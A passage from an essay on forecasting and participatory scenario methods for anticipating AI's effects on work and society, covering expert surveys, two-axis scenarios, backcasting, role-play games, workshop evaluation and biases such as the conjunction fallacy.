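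The argument is also much weaker for most other effects of AI. Statisticians have decades of data on employment, wages and life expectancy, and forecasters can check some of their predictions every year.

### Selection, incentives and missing questions

Good accuracy scores cannot correct for who decided to take part. In the 2022 tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an Effective Altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers quoted these figures from the tournament's report in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, and one suggested that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world might be unusually open to strange ideas. This guess would be easy to test by giving the same questions to well-paid specialists who had shown no prior interest in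 the subject.

Incentives can cause errors that a larger panel will not remove. If every forecast has the same variance σ² and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n forecasts is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With a correlation of 0.5, the average of thirty forecasts is about as reliable as the average of two independent forecasts. Correlations this high are plausible when experts work for the same few companies, apply to the same funders or read the same reports. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing most in AI are often the ones that predict the fastest progress. Their spending is weak evidence for their predictions, because the predictions also help to justify the spending. The RAND report recommends that forecasting organisations be independent of the companies whose futures they predict.

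Readers should look for evidence of bias in experts' forecasts rather than dismiss experts just because they have something to gain. Tetlock and colleagues expected nuclear specialists to exaggerate the spread of nuclear weapons, because this would make the specialists' work seem more important. But when the specialists put the probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists.

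None of these checks can detect an effect of AI that the survey left out. A panel in 2015 could have been perfectly calibrated on self-driving cars and factory robots without anyone mentioning students who get a chatbot to write their essays. A school that relied on that panel would have been unprepared. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people with opposing views should take turns nominating questions, so that neither side can fill the survey with questions that suit it. But both sides may overlook the same things, especially if they are all forecasters and researchers. An organiser can get some idea of how much a survey misses by listing, every few years, the effects of AI that schools, courts and unions are dealing with, and counting how many the earlier survey asked about.

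## Building scenarios with participants

People who build scenarios together can bring up effects of AI that a survey left out. But the organiser chooses the topic, the participants and the briefing beforehand, and often writes the final text, so she can shape the scenarios a great deal.

### Seven steps and their choices

Most exercises follow the same sequence, whatever technique they use.

1. Fix the decision that the scenarios should inform and how far ahead they should look. Someone has to set the question.
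2. Recruit participants, either as a cross-section of the public or from the groups with most at stake.
3. Brief them on the technology, which means deciding how much to tell them about its risks.
4. Gather drivers, the developments that could push events one way or another, and decide who shortens the list.
5. Build the scenarios and decide who writes the final text.
6. Draw out the consequences, and decide whose lives to look at.
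7. Return the results to the people who will make the decision, ideally after they have promised to reply.

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), through which employers, trade unions and other organisations advise the EU's institutions, held two scenario workshops in 2024 for an opinion on AI at work. According to the employers' account in the EESC's *Record of the Proceedings* (2025), the workers' group had proposed to examine how trade unions could prevent and minimise AI's negative effects. The Committee later merged this proposal with a request from Poland, which was about to take over the presidency of the EU Council, for an opinion on AI's potential and risks. Participants asked only about negative effects would probably have talked about surveillance and dismissals, whereas a question that includes AI's potential also invites stories about safer and less tedious jobs.

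The wording matters just as much in research. When Kieslich and colleagues collected 119 stories about generative AI and the news, they asked only for risks and negative impacts, so the stories' gloom is not evidence that the writers were pessimists. A later study, *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), let 106 people in the United States choose between desirable and undesirable effects of personal chatbots and asked why those effects mattered to them.

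Recruitment is hard because most of the people who come like the subject. In *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags describe the Global AI Dialogues, one-day events held in the second half of 2024 for 284 members of the public in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia. The organisers drew participants partly at random from those who had registered, so that most groups were mixed in gender, age and knowledge of AI. This could not correct for everyone having volunteered to spend a day discussing AI.

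A briefing informs the discussion, but it also gives participants ideas. One to two weeks before the dialogues, participants received reading material that experts had checked. On the day, they heard short talks and tried the tools themselves. Facilitators later handed out cards with criticisms from academic research. An organiser should write down the group's own list of risks before showing such cards, because afterwards nobody can tell which risks people would have thought of on their own. In their briefing, Kieslich and colleagues listed inaccuracy, missing attribution and bias as limitations of generative AI, and inaccuracy became one of the most common worries in the stories. They did not list environmental harm, and no story mentioned it. The briefing may not be the reason, since environmental harm also gets little attention in public debate.

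Who writes the final text deserves more attention than it gets. *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes the usual practice, in which participants choose the important trends and specialists turn these into finished scenarios. Participants cannot see how the specialists got from the trends to the scenarios. Texts that participants write themselves are rougher. One of the EESC's scenarios contains the same sentence about worsening working conditions twice, which suggests that nobody edited it much. If specialists write the text, participants should at least see the final version and be able to record an objection to any sentence in it.

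Returning the results is easiest when somebody is obliged to respond to them. The EESC's members voted on the opinion in January 2025, and the European Commission issued a formal reply, which the EESC published as *Follow-up from the Commission*. The organiser of an independent workshop has no right to such a reply, and so has to find an interested official before the event.

### The two-axis method

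The two-axis method turns two uncertainties into four scenarios. In an invented example, a region has 60,000 office workers who handle orders, invoices and customer enquiries. In 2027, its employment agency has to decide which training to pay for over the next decade. It invites 24 people, including clerks, employers, union officials, college teachers and school-leavers, to work through six steps.

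1. Everyone writes down developments that could affect office jobs in the region by 2036, one to a card, and the group merges the duplicates.
2. The group sets aside whatever is nearly certain. Many of the region's clerks will retire by 2036, so this belongs in all four scenarios.
3. Participants score the other developments for how much they matter and how uncertain they are. They choose two that score high on both, that the agency cannot control, and that could vary independently.
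4. They describe both ends of each axis in concrete terms.
5. They cross the axes and write an account of how the region could get from 2027 to each of the four corners.
6. They ask what each future would mean for particular people and for the agency.

Suppose the group builds its scenarios around how much office work AI systems can do without supervision and what employers do with the money they save. The agency has little influence over either, because most of the large employers have head offices elsewhere.

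| | Employers expand in the region | Employers cut costs |
|---|---|---|
| **AI needs close supervision** | *Busy offices.* Each clerk handles more orders, firms compete for staff, and the agency cannot fill its courses. | *The closed door.* Firms do not replace clerks who retire. Hardly anyone loses a job, but school-leavers cannot find a first one. |
| **AI works largely alone** | *Changing trades.* Half the office jobs disappear, while the same firms look for technicians and sales staff. | *Empty offices.* Half the office jobs disappear, and tax revenue falls just as demand for retraining peaks. |

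The agency might not have thought of the closed door without this exercise. If it judged AI's effect by counting redundancies, it would see nothing wrong.

Step 3 has the most influence on the result. Ten developments make 45 possible pairs, and a group that chose European law and energy prices would have told four quite different stories. Participants can test a pair by asking whether both ends of one axis remain possible at each end of the other. Companies' investment in AI and the number of AI systems they install would fail this test, because two of the four combinations would be very hard to believe.

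The EESC's workshop on 27 June 2024 used two axes and followed a method from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, according to the EESC's *Outcome of Foresight workshops*. The axes were geopolitical tension and the social acceptance of AI, and the four resulting scenarios for 2035 are in the EESC's *The future of AI in the world of work* (2024).

| | High social acceptance of AI | Low social acceptance of AI |
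|---|---|---|
| **Low geopolitical tension** | *Artificial Intelligence for all.* Countries agree minimum standards, and workers help to design and audit AI systems. | *AI in spite of us.* Large technology companies sway governments, and people who refuse to work with AI live on the margins. |
| **High geopolitical tension** | *AI for us.* Defence spending drives AI. People work fewer hours for the same pay, under heavy state surveillance. | *AI for the few.* Distrust keeps AI out of most European companies, which lose ground to foreign competitors. |

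The scenarios usefully distinguish accepting AI from using it. People distrust AI in both low-acceptance futures, but companies hardly use it in one and use it everywhere in the other.

The acceptance axis also contains a second variable, which is negotiation between employers and workers over AI. They negotiate effectively in both high-acceptance futures and not at all in the two low-acceptance ones. Negotiation plausibly builds trust, but the scenarios cannot be used to test this because they never separate the two. By contrast, one of the Vienna Chamber of Labour's scenarios for 2040 combines high trust in AI with little say for workers. The EESC has no such scenario, and none in which strong unions bargain over systems that their members still distrust. Its opinion then recommended more negotiation between employers and workers. Negotiation accompanies every good outcome in the scenarios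 because their writers assumed it would.

### Scenario workshops

A group can build a scenario without axes. In a typical workshop, the facilitator gives each group a question and sometimes a type of future. Participants first write down ideas alone, so that the most confident speaker does not set the direction. They then pick ideas that could belong to the same world, describe a day in the life of someone there, and ask what must have happened between now and then. Finally, the other groups look for gaps in the scenario.

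At the Berlin workshop on liberal societies in 2036, the organisers assigned each group a type of future. In *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias*, Hermann (2026) describes guiding the utopian group of five. She was sceptical, because hopeful scenarios in her earlier workshops had been full of flying cars or had assumed that well-informed people always decide correctly. Her group began by listing uses of AI they would welcome, such as assistants that help citizens deal with public offices, along with rules against business models that divide society. They then sketched a day in the life of a teenager called Kai, in which AI stays mostly in the background. One participant told her that he had never thought so positively about the future.

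Assigning the types guarantees variety and gives people permission to be hopeful, but it also means the mood of a scenario doesn't show what its makers expect. Participants had one hour of the three-hour workshop to build scenarios, and Kai's day is much easier to describe in an hour than the laws and investments that would make it possible.

A pilot workshop in Prague had even less time. Pazour (2026), in *How can new technologies transform democratic systems?*, reports that it was held on 13 March 2026 for citizens of different ages with an interest in technology. The Technology Centre Prague's *Workshop Agenda* (2026) allowed 100 minutes for three 40-minute discussion rounds, which was 20 minutes too few. After lunch, each group had half an hour to turn its wishes, concerns, needs and opportunities into a long-term scenario. A group can agree on an outline in that time, but it would need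 either another session or someone else to write it up.

Participants in the Global AI Dialogues spent more of the day on consequences. Each group, usually of four to seven people, chose a "what if" question, such as what would happen if public services adopted generative AI. They wrote the direct consequences around the question, then the consequences of those consequences. They voted on which mattered most, judged how likely and serious those were, and listed the people and organisations who could do something about them.

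After the dialogues, 96% to 100% of the participants in each country who had discussed generative AI said it could be part of a desirable future if it met certain requirements. For technology that analyses faces, the range was 75% to 100%, and participants in India and Germany were more critical than those in Bolivia, Nigeria and Japan. The condition makes these figures less striking, because someone who opposes a technology today can still accept it under strict enough requirements. Overall, 93% of those who discussed generative AI and 96% of those who discussed facial analysis wanted legally binding rules. The researchers had chosen the topics for each technology beforehand. For generative AI these were education, public services and the creative industries, so the results contain little about employment in other fields.

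### Stories written in a survey

In survey-based scenario-writing, participants write separately instead of meeting. The researcher recruits people from several groups, explains the technology, asks each person for a short story, removes unusable stories, and sorts the effects described in the rest into themes. This prevents anyone from dominating a discussion, but participants also cannot build on each other's ideas.

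Kieslich and colleagues tested the task in two workshops and a pilot survey of 30 people, who found it hard to invent characters unlike themselves. In the final version, news consumers, content creators and technology developers therefore each wrote about a character from their own group. They had about 300 words to show how generative AI could harm the news environment in their society in five years' time. Each story needed a setting, characters and a plot, and the researchers paid a bonus for the most creative, specific, believable and plausible ones. The basic fee was £11, so the 156 stories cost a little over £1,700 before the survey company's charges, far less than a series of workshops across the EU.

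The researchers discarded 20 stories as off topic and another 17 because they suspected that a language model had written them. They removed any story that showed at least two of four signs of this, which included a writing time under 20 minutes and a high score from an AI detector. Each group had begun with 52 stories, and 35 remained from news consumers, 41 from content creators and 43 from developers. The news consumers, who had the least professional knowledge, lost a third of their stories, mostly for being off topic. An organiser who wants to hear what specialists overlook should read off-topic stories before discarding them.

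Two of the researchers independently coded the same 30 stories and agreed on a scheme, and one then coded the rest. They identified ten themes. Job losses, false news and political polarisation came up in all three groups. News consumers wrote more about mental health and whether they could trust what they read. Content creators described the decline of journalism in the most detail, and developers were the most likely to propose technical remedies.

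These differences may come partly from the instructions. A story about a reader naturally deals with trust and distress, and a story about a journalist deals with journalism, whoever writes it. To test this, researchers could ask half of each group to write about someone from another group, although the pilot suggests people would find this difficult.

Survey respondents also judged whether a legal duty to label AI-generated content would have changed the story. The most common answer in every group was that it would be highly effective, from 34% of content creators to 44% of developers. Content creators were also the most likely to expect no effect, at 29%, compared with 15% of news consumers. Those percentages represent only eleven and five people, so the difference doesn't establish what journalists think about labelling, but it is a reason to ask them.

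### Backcasting

Backcasting means working back from a desired future. The Canadian researcher John Robinson named it in the early 1980s, in work on energy policy. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, lists backcasting and strategic foresight as two of five separate approaches to the future of work. An organiser can also use backcasting after an explorative method, as the employment agency does here.

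1. State the goal so that people could later agree whether the region had reached it. The agency's participants want everyone who loses an office job to start another job or paid training within six months.
2. Describe the present in the same terms. The agency now pays for 500 one-year training places a year.
3. Work out what the goal requires when conditions are hardest. If AI removes 30,000 office jobs over the six years from 2030 to 2035, the region will lose 5,000 a year. Retirement and people who leave by choice account for 3,000 of these, so up to 2,000 people a year will need a place.
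4. Go back one stage at a time, asking what must already have happened and who has to do it.
5. Stop at something that a person in the room can do this year.
6. Check the plan against each of the explorative scenarios.

The fourth step produces a table that the participants fill in from the top.

| By | What must have happened | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| **2030** | 2,000 training places are open, and employers give six months' notice of job cuts | Colleges and employers |
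| **2029** | Colleges have hired teachers, and employers have said which qualifications they will accept | Colleges and employers |
| **2028** | The regional parliament has voted the money, and unions and employers have signed an agreement on notice | Parliament, unions and employers |
| **2027** | The agency has published its estimate and invited both sides to negotiate | The agency |

Working back shows that the parliament has to vote two years before any jobs disappear. If it waited until the losses began in 2030, the new training places would open in 2032. By then the region would have been short of 1,500 places a year for two years, and 3,000 people could have gone without training.

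When the participants check the plan in step 6, they find two faults. In the empty offices scenario, people would finish their courses but find no work, so the plan also needs a way to create jobs. In the closed door scenario, hardly anyone loses a job, so the region would meet its goal while school-leavers stayed unemployed. The participants should therefore rewrite the goal to include first jobs. They should also ask the clerks whether they want retraining, since some might prefer shorter hours in their current jobs.

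Groups in the Global AI Dialogues ended their day with a backcast, using cards that suggested kinds of steps. For generative AI, the researchers grouped the resulting measures under five headings: education, technical innovation, regulation, infrastructure, and expertise in the fields that use the technology. Almost any government could endorse this list, but a ministry would find it more useful if it included dates and named the bodies responsible.

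The second workshop, on 26 September 2024, produced the EESC's *An ideal vision of AI in the world of work* (2024). It describes a 2035 in which people still decide on dismissals, employers consult workers on AI from the start, and women whose clerical tasks AI has taken over can retrain. The vision does not include the steps for getting there, and the EESC's members disagreed about them. The EESC's *Pro-worker AI* summarises the Committee's opinion, which called for a new EU legal instrument on negotiating over AI at work. Members of the employers' group proposed a rival text, arguing that the EU already had 116 digital laws and should enforce those first. The rival text lost by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions.

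Both texts supported negotiation between employers and workers, and both wanted people to stay in control of AI. Members agreed on many of the goals but disagreed about how to reach them. A backcast would have brought the dispute over new legislation into the workshop, where participants could have examined it before positions hardened, though it might not have produced agreement.

### Role-play

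In a role-play exercise, participants act as governments, companies or other organisations, and their moves determine how the scenario unfolds. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys methods from science fiction to expert surveys and concludes that participatory workshops, scenarios and role-plays are perhaps the most promising, provided that they are realistic and draw on data. Avin later helped create Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, so he is not a neutral judge of these methods.

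*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules of a game about the race to develop AI. Two teams represent states, such as the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides how to spend its AI research effort. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done. A facilitator then uses scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power to work out the combined result, and describes the new situation. Research gradually unlocks more capable AI. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and it is possible for every team to lose.

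The three main facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, mostly with 8 to 12 players, and later compared their recollections. Spying and cyberattacks were widespread. Company teams stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Alliances usually formed along national lines, and the side losing the race often used military force to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI. Cooperation was rare unless a government imposed it.

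These games are evidence of how informed people behave under these rules, and much weaker evidence of how states would behave. The rules start a race and reward winning it. The facilitators who judged the results of the players' moves also designed the game and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge pushing the stories in particular directions. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from circles already interested in AI risk. American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other, so they may well have had more trouble portraying the leaders of China.

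The writer of a scenario decides what every character does, and can make a rival government sign a treaty because the plot requires it. In a role-playing game, the people playing that government can refuse, or sign and then cheat. Role-play is therefore good at revealing when a plan depends on someone else's goodwill. However, a single game follows only one path, and the frequency of an outcome over many games is not its probability in the real world.

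Participants in Intelligence Rising also speak for someone else. A clerk at a scenario workshop can say what she wants from AI, but in this game she would have to say what a technology company wants. No team represents workers, though an organiser can change the roles. The employment agency could set up teams for employers, unions, colleges and itself, and play through the years from 2027 to 2030. If the employers' team secretly cut its staff just before the agreement on notice took effect, the agency would learn that its backcast relied on a promise that employers had a reason to break.

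### Generative AI in workshops

Software has helped with this kind of work for more than a decade, mainly by searching patents, publications and news for emerging trends. Generative AI can also draft and illustrate scenarios. Persson and colleagues tested the drafting in a full-day workshop for the Swedish city of Borås, in which ten managers from the city's energy and environmental company considered the future of recycling.

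The participants worked from a grid of seven themes they had helped develop at an earlier workshop. Each theme had two or three possible directions, such as cheap, uncertain or scarce energy, for a total of 288 combinations. Two groups each chose one direction per theme and named their scenario. A facilitator turned the choices into prompts for ChatGPT 3.5, which drafted the scenarios, set in 2045, while the participants listened to a presentation. The facilitators and participants then revised the drafts and discussed which skills the company would need more or less of in each future.

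The method is quick enough for participants to compare the text with their choices on the same day. But the managers taking part chose the trends, while ChatGPT supplied the effects. In a scenario that the researchers had prepared earlier in the same way, private companies manage most waste, and this leads them to design products that are easier to recycle. One of the groups chose the same direction, but in their scenario private management leads to poor coordination and inefficiency. A city council might argue for years about the effects of private waste management. Persson and colleagues report that some participants noticed a similar problem when ChatGPT described something they considered bad as good, and that this started a discussion.

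Current models write far better than ChatGPT 3.5, but they still lack information about what participants believe about private waste companies unless someone supplies it. A facilitator can ask the group to write down the effect of each trend before anyone enters a prompt. She can also request two drafts that assume opposite effects and let the group choose between them. Persson and colleagues also worry that a model trained on existing text will produce familiar futures. This matters less when managers are building their first scenario than when an exercise is meant to find something new.

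Six of the ten participants answered a survey in the weeks after the workshop. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average ratings were 3.8 for whether creating a scenario had made them feel ownership of it, 4.3 for whether ChatGPT had added value, and 3.5 for the clarity of the method. One of the six remembered "almost nothing" about the scenarios. There was no comparison group working without ChatGPT, so the feeling of ownership could have come from choosing the trends, the discussion, or spending a day with colleagues. The four who did not reply may also have felt less attached to the result.

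The researchers also wanted to know whether people become biased towards a scenario they helped to make. Three of the six thought their own group's scenario captured the future best, which Persson and colleagues take as a sign of no bias. But there were four scenarios to choose from, so picking at random would have produced one or two such answers. With only six people, the result is consistent with either a strong bias or none.

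## Judging what a participatory scenario exercise has achieved

Organisers often evaluate a workshop by asking participants what they thought of it, as Persson and colleagues did in Borås. High ratings show that people found the workshop worthwhile, but they are poor evidence for the four larger claims organisers make for participatory scenarios. Each of those claims needs its own test.

| Claim | A fair test |
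|---|---|
| **Participants find effects of AI that experts miss** | Give experts and other people the same question, briefing and time. Count the effects that only the second group lists, and ask independent judges how much they matter. |
| **Taking part improves judgement** | Randomly assign people to scenarios or to another method that takes as long, then give them problems on which some answers are clearly better than others. |
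| **The results change decisions** | Ask officials to write down their plans beforehand, then compare what they do with what similar bodies do without an exercise. |
| **Decisions become more legitimate** | Find out who could influence the decision, and whether people who lose by it accept it more readily. |

### Effects that experts miss

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, come close to the first test. They asked 42 domain experts and 42 laypeople to work out the consequences of AI products, including a toy that answers children's questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app for arranging an assisted death. Each person worked alone with a futures wheel, a diagram with the product in the centre and three successive rounds of consequences around it. The researchers merged duplicates, and another 120 experts rated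 the resulting risks.

Twenty-four experts and 24 laypeople worked without help from AI. The experts produced between 7 and 17 distinct risks per product, and the laypeople between 14 and 20. For the griefbot, the raters judged 43% of the laypeople's risks to be systemic, meaning they could spread widely through society, compared with 12% of the experts'. But for the assisted-death app, they judged all of the experts' risks to be systemic. The laypeople often described broad dangers as threats to a particular person, who might lose a job or no longer know what was real.

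The laypeople's longer lists are encouraging, but they don't show that laypeople notice what experts miss. A longer list may be the shorter one with trivial additions. The ratings also favour widespread harms, since judges asked whether a risk is systemic will give little credit to a serious harm that affects few people.

The same study undermines a common reason for holding a workshop, getting as many ideas as possible. The researchers gave six copies of a language model different attitudes to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", and had them work through the same wheel. On average, one run produced 27 distinct risks for the toy and 47 for the griefbot. A separate panel of experts assessed a selection of these risks and judged 93% of them systemic. The models' wording may have raised that figure, because phrases such as "regulatory fragmentation" sound like society-wide problems whether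 or not there is much thought behind them.

Seven senior specialists then reviewed the risks the models had listed for the three less developed products and added 19 more. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was harming them, and whether the school or the police would ever find out. Another pointed out that griefbots might take over the arrangement of funerals, which families and religious communities now handle. The specialists also rejected some of the models' risks because they applied to any use of AI. An organiser can therefore get a long first list from a model with little effort, and use the workshop to find effects that take knowledge of a particular setting to spot. But because specialists added the 19 risks, this result is not evidence for inviting laypeople.

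The stories about AI and the news provide some evidence on that point. Kieslich and colleagues compared them with published lists of generative AI's risks, which researchers had mostly compiled from earlier literature. The stories contained more about media workers' finances and moral dilemmas, but they didn't include the environmental harms found in the published lists. Some participants in Poland connected AI-generated disinformation with Russia's war against Ukraine, a link that could easily be missing from a general list.

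This supports a modest version of the claim, that people notice effects connected with their own work or country. But the comparison was uneven, because the published lists covered language models or image generators in general, while the stories had to be about news. In a fairer test, the specialists who compile such lists would write stories under the same instructions.

### Effects on judgement

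*Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* lists the benefits that management writers attribute to scenario planning, including better learning, weaker biases and better strategic options. Few experiments have tested these benefits. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier ones, all with students, and two of these gave conflicting results on whether scenarios make people more or less confident.

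*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment on framing bias with 252 graduate management students. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described in another way. For example, people may support a plan that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" and oppose one that "loses 400 of 600". Scenario planning reduced this bias and had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools did. Reducing the bias is a real improvement, because the wording should make no difference. The evidence on decision quality is weaker, since the students assessed their own decisions.

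In *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (2016), Phadnis and colleagues describe three field experiments they ran with experts who were considering long-term investments in US transport infrastructure. Two to six days before a workshop, each participant judged whether to invest in elements of the transport system. At the workshop, participants worked with scenarios from a set of four and then judged the investments again. The companies and agencies involved planned to use the results, so the experts had more reason to take the task seriously than student participants usually do.

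On average, the experts' confidence did not change, but they revised their opinions of particular investments. Phadnis and colleagues report that experts viewed an investment more favourably after using a scenario in which they found it useful, and less favourably after one in which they did not. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's summary, participants often changed their choices dramatically and tended to move towards more flexible ones.

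A changed opinion is not necessarily a better one, and it would take decades to learn which roads and ports were worth building. The result also shows how much the person who selects the scenarios can influence participants. If participants in a workshop on office work considered only futures in which most clerical jobs disappear, they would probably leave more favourable to a large retraining fund, however unlikely those futures were. An organiser can check for this by giving different groups different scenarios and comparing their recommendations.

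Both studies also leave questions about participation unanswered. Phadnis and colleagues tested a single use of scenarios, so their study doesn't show whether the effect lasts. Their experts also worked with existing scenarios, and people who build their own may become more attached to them.

### Why a fuller story feels likelier

Scenarios can make judgement worse as well as better, because a detailed story is persuasive. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a forecasting task to 115 people at a congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and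 0.47% for both events.

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone, which it can never be. The likely explanation is that an invasion supplies a reason for the suspension. People who read only about the suspension had to think of a reason themselves, and many probably couldn't find a good one.

A scenario gives a reason for each step. Suppose a workshop produces this story (the numbers are invented). AI takes over most invoicing in a region, so companies stop hiring school-leavers for their offices. The school-leavers apply for courses in the skilled trades instead, the colleges run short of teachers, and waiting lists grow to two years. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. It feels more likely than that because readers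 consider the steps one at a time, and each follows naturally from the last.

The story can also make its ending seem to depend on the events that lead up to it. Two-year waiting lists might have other causes, such as many teachers retiring at once. If there is a 40% chance of such waiting lists when the story doesn't come true, their total probability is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.4, or about 60%. A college that planned for them only if AI took over invoicing would often be unprepared.

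Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in a 2008 criticism of energy scenarios that detail makes a scenario seem more probable to most people and makes it harder for them to imagine other routes to the same outcome. Analysts who rely on a few elaborate storylines will therefore tend to underestimate how widely future energy use and emissions could vary.

Scenario planners reply that they do not claim their scenarios are likely. Franco, Meadows and Armstrong (2013), in *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop*, compare scenarios to wind tunnels, in which an organisation tests whether its strategy can withstand a turbulent environment. On this view, a benefits office can learn a lot from imagining that a third of the region's clerks lose their jobs in one year, even if this will probably never happen.

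The reply defends improbable scenarios well, but it doesn't answer Morgan and Keith's complaint about the range of outcomes, because a wind tunnel tests only the conditions that someone has thought to create. Scenario writers also can't control what readers infer. The analysts in Istanbul gave the more detailed event a higher probability, although nobody had told them it was likely.

An organiser can measure how much a scenario's story makes its ending seem more likely by giving half of her readers the whole scenario and the other half only the ending, then asking all of them how likely the ending is. If those who read the whole scenario give much higher answers, she should shorten the story or publish it with a second route to the same ending. During the workshop, she can ask each group for three different ways its final situation could arise.

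### Whether decisions change

*Democratising Futures, Reinvigorating Democracy?* (Trowbridge, 2024) follows three European municipalities that tried participatory methods between November 2021 and May 2023. The subject was local democracy, but an exercise about AI would face much the same obstacles. Municipal teams trained by researchers ran two sets of activities. In the first, residents interviewed each other about their experiences of democracy and used the recordings to discuss possible changes. In the second, residents and others made models, collages or photographs of a future they could imagine, then discussed what would have to happen to reach it.

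All three municipalities later used the results in pilot projects in the same research programme. Some also used them to set neighbourhood priorities or inform development strategies. Others mentioned team-building, which may be useful but is not a decision. The evidence comes mainly from questionnaires completed by the municipalities that had run the activities, with no comparison to places that had not. It therefore shows that officials used the results, but not that they would have chosen different priorities without them.

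The officials explained what had stopped them from doing more. One said that many of the findings needed political initiative and that drastic changes were risky with elections approaching. Others described politicians who were not open to the results, or colleagues who did not know how to use them. The officials also trusted statistics and opinion polls more, and considered them quicker to collect and less biased.

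This preference is partly reasonable, because an official can't tell from a small workshop's vision how many other residents want the same thing. An organiser can find out by turning the workshop's main proposals into survey questions that state each proposal's likely cost, and putting them to a representative sample of residents.

Computing researchers rarely provide this kind of evidence in one place. Barnett and colleagues sorted the 59 scenario papers in their review by main aim: 22 set out to learn what people need and value, 12 to help marginalised groups imagine technological futures, 10 to encourage ethical reflection, 10 to anticipate threats, and 5 to explore reactions to new technologies. The review records these aims and how far people participated, but not whether any company or government later acted differently. A follow-up could ask the research team behind each paper which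 products or policies, if any, changed as a result, and check their answers with the people who made those decisions.

### How participation goes wrong

Some failures occur only in participatory exercises. Most of these leave signs that an organiser can look for while there is still time to change the process.

| Failure | How it shows | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| **The organiser's framing** | Scenarios repeat the examples or mood of the briefing | Collect ideas before the briefing, and give some groups a differently worded question |
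| **Uneven technical knowledge** | A story needs AI to do something impossible, or everyone defers to one specialist | Have an adviser answer questions and mark errors, but not rewrite the story |
| **Dominant voices** | Most ideas in the final text come from one or two people's notes | Start with private notes and ask each person to speak before anyone speaks twice |
| **Borrowed film plots** | Several groups invent the same hero, villain or rebellious machine | Set the story in a real workplace and ask what happens in an ordinary week |
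| **Short horizons** | Everything in the story could happen next year with existing products | Keep asking what would follow, and study a past change that took equally long |
| **Small, unrepresentative groups** | Participants differ in age, education or work from the people affected | Pay participants, recruit through community organisations and hold several workshops |
| **Results nobody has to use** | No official can name an open decision that the results could affect | Get a written promise of a reply, with a date, before inviting anyone |

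Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' ideas were not always realistic. A total ban on generative AI, for instance, might conflict with freedom of expression. They suggest having experts or members of the public assess the scenarios afterwards. But if experts remove whatever seems implausible to them, they may remove the effects they had overlooked. The organiser should keep the original scenarios and publish the experts' objections beside them.

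Familiar plots are harder to spot when they are realistic. Many of the stories about the news featured a brave investigative journalist who fights misinformation, a character most people know from films. A writer who uses this hero doesn't have to explain which newspaper would pay for the investigation, or what would happen if nobody believed it. But fiction can also be useful. One of the papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed used the television series *Black Mirror* to make computing students think about ethics.

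Participants need more than a distant date to help them think about the long run. According to Fröhling and colleagues, research on how people will use future computing technology seldom looks 10 to 50 years ahead. They recommend comparisons with earlier technologies, such as the image-editing software that spread in the 1990s. People first worried about manipulated pictures. Later, the loss of trust in journalism became a broader problem, and news organisations set up teams to verify images. Workshop participants who start from this history can ask what slower change might follow from today's worries about AI-generated video.

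A small group can miss people even when the organiser chooses it at random. If one person in twenty has a job that AI will affect in an unusual way, a random group of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.95²⁰). With three such groups, the chance that all three miss them is about 5%. But most groups are not random. Kieslich and colleagues analysed stories about the news from 119 people, of whom 106 were White and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree.

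Trowbridge found that recruitment could fail even when the organisers had good guidance. In one municipality, staff had little interest in involving young people, the group they were supposed to reach. Trowbridge suggests going to events that people already attend, as organisers did in the French town of Marcoussis, instead of inviting them to give up half a day or more.

### Who is entitled to speak, and does it count without power?

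Some people would support participation even if it produced no new ideas. They argue that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, that AI will affect nearly everyone, and that participatory scenarios give people a say. They conclude that decisions that draw on these scenarios are more legitimate than decisions that officials and companies make alone.

"Legitimate" can mean that people accept a decision or that those who made it had the right to make it. Researchers could test acceptance by telling a random half of the public that a policy came from a citizens' workshop and the other half that a ministry wrote it. Answers from people who dislike the policy would be the most informative. Trowbridge cites earlier work according to which citizen participation increases trust and legitimacy, but the evidence from the three municipalities comes from participants and officials, not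 from residents who did not take part.

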